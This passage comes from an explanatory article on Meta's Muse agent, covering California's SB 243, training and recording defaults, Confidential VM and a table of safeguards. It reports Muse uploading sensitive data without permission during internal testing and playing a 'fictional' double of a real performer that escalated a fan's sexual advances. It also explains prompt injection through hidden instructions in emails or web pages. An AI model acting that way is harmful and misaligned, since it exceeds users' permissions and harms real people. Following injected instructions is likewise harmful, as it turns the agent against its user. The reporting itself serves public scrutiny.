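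The part of the definition about social needs is the hardest to apply. Meta promotes Muse for errands, but the legal definition depends on what a system is capable of, and people have used Muse for much more intimate conversations. *'No One Is Like This'* (Cole, 2026) describes a test in which the adult performer Vanniall pretended to be one of her own fans and asked Muse to play her at a convention. Muse refused to play her as someone who never said no, and refused to infer her consent from her professional work. But it played a "fictional" version that Cole described as indistinguishable from the real woman, and this character accepted and escalated the fan's sexual advances.

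One performer's test makes it difficult to argue that Muse can only manage calendars. It can't show how often Muse behaves as it did in the test, and it doesn't show that anyone became attached.

The law exempts bots "used only for" purposes such as customer service, technical assistance, and productivity and analysis related to source information. Meta might rely on the word "productivity", but the word "only" is a serious obstacle because the agent also plays bosses, interviewers and lovers. A separate exemption covers stand-alone voice assistants that don't sustain a relationship or tend to provoke emotional responses. Muse Charm would have difficulty qualifying because it connects to an agent that remembers its user.

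Based on its text alone, SB 243 probably covers Muse, though no court seems to have decided the question. The practical effects would be modest for most adults. Meta would need to publish a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. It would also have to disclose that Muse is AI wherever a reasonable person might think it was human. People are unlikely to mistake Jolly for a human, but they could more plausibly mistake a realistic avatar with a convincing voice for one.

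When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the law also requires the chatbot, by default, to remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. The operator must also take measures against sexually explicit images. Meta could say that an adults-only service has no known minors, but that would be harder to maintain if its own age-detection system had marked the same person's Instagram account as a teenager's. A court would have to decide whether such an estimate counts as knowledge. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

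### What Meta can see and keep

By default, Meta can use conversations with Muse to train its AI models. Fried reported this in September, and GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026) reported the same default when Muse reached the European Union on 7 December. Users can opt out by switching off "Help improve our AI models" in Settings, under Data controls. This also excludes earlier conversations from future development, but it presumably won't remove anything an existing model has already learned.

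Opting out of training does not stop Muse from reading a connected email inbox. The user has to disconnect the account separately, and their conversations may still be used for training if they do only that.

Meta excludes interactions that contain private messages, such as emails and Instagram direct messages, from training, but users can also reveal sensitive information in conversations that contain none. For example, a user might ask Muse to play their manager so they can rehearse resigning, and say aloud that they are leaving because of an illness. That rehearsal could be eligible for training unless the user has opted out. Voice makes such disclosures more likely, because people tend to ramble when they talk and can't delete a sentence before sending it.

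It is unclear whether Meta keeps the sound of a Muse call or only a transcript. A recording can reveal more than a transcript, such as an accent, a cough, a person's mood or somebody else in the room. Meta's *AI GLASSES LEGAL* page says that Meta by default stores both recordings and transcripts of conversations with Meta AI on its glasses, and uses them to improve its products. Those terms are for a different assistant, so they don't establish what happens on a Muse call, but users have reason to check the terms again when Muse arrives on the glasses.

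Sheasha (2026), a Meta engineering executive, writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that each user's virtual machine sends out limited data for inference (generating a response) and telemetry (usually technical reports on how software is running). Separate models and classifiers scan what goes to and from the main model for attacks and other dangers, so software checks conversations even if no Meta employee reads them. The account dates from September, before calls were available.

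A private virtual machine protects a customer's data from other customers, but not necessarily from the company that owns the server. Meta has promised an option called Muse Confidential VM, which Android Authority's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026) reported in September would arrive later in the year and prevent even Meta from seeing a user's data. The promise implies that Meta has some technical means of access to data in the standard version, though that doesn't mean its staff look at it.

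Confidential computing usually keeps data encrypted in a computer's memory and lets the user's device check which software is running before it sends anything. For Muse, Meta would have to protect both the stored files and the step where models process the user's words to answer questions and generate speech. As of 7 December, there was no sign that Confidential VM had been released, which left Meta a little over three weeks to meet its schedule.

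### Meta's safeguards beside the criticisms

| Criticism | Meta's safeguard | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A cute avatar makes people careless about approvals | The Sentinel stops sensitive actions until the user agrees | People can agree without reading |
| People forget what they have connected | Users can disconnect services or set time limits | They have to remember to do it |
| Meta will use Muse for advertising | Meta says it keeps conversations and virtual-machine data out of its ad systems | Users have to take Meta's word for it |
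| Meta learns from private conversations | An opt-out, and no training on private messages | Training is on by default |
| Meta can see the user's data | Confidential VM | Still only a promise on 7 December |
| The mascot attracts children | A minimum age of 18 | Enforcement is unclear, and children can borrow phones |
| People may become attached | Users can hide the avatar and reduce unprompted suggestions | Muse can still be warm or flattering in text |

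Some of these safeguards work no matter how much the user likes the avatar. When the Sentinel needs approval, the app shows the request directly, as GeekRadar noted, so the user can check an email's recipient without relying on Jolly's description. A time limit on a permission protects better against forgetfulness, which worried Dellinger, because access ends even if the user never thinks about it again.

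Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told Fried he was concerned about microphones and cameras in everyday devices, which can record people who never agreed to any terms. This objection is harder for Meta to meet, because confidential processing could hide those recordings from Meta, but the bystanders would still have been recorded.

Muse can also cause harm without anyone at Meta looking at the data. Employees who tested it before launch reported that it had uploaded sensitive information without permission, according to internal posts that Reuters saw and NDTV described. Meta had not commented on the incidents. Sheasha acknowledged that Muse "can and will still make mistakes" and said Meta had designed the system assuming the agent might be under attack.

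One such attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page in the hope that the agent will follow them. Meta keeps the user's real login details out of the agent's reach, so a successful attacker can't simply ask Muse for a password. It also pays outsiders who find weaknesses, with rewards of up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user and up to $300,000 overall. Jolly could keep smiling and chatting during an attack, because the avatar's expression follows the conversation and doesn't show what the agent is doing in the background.
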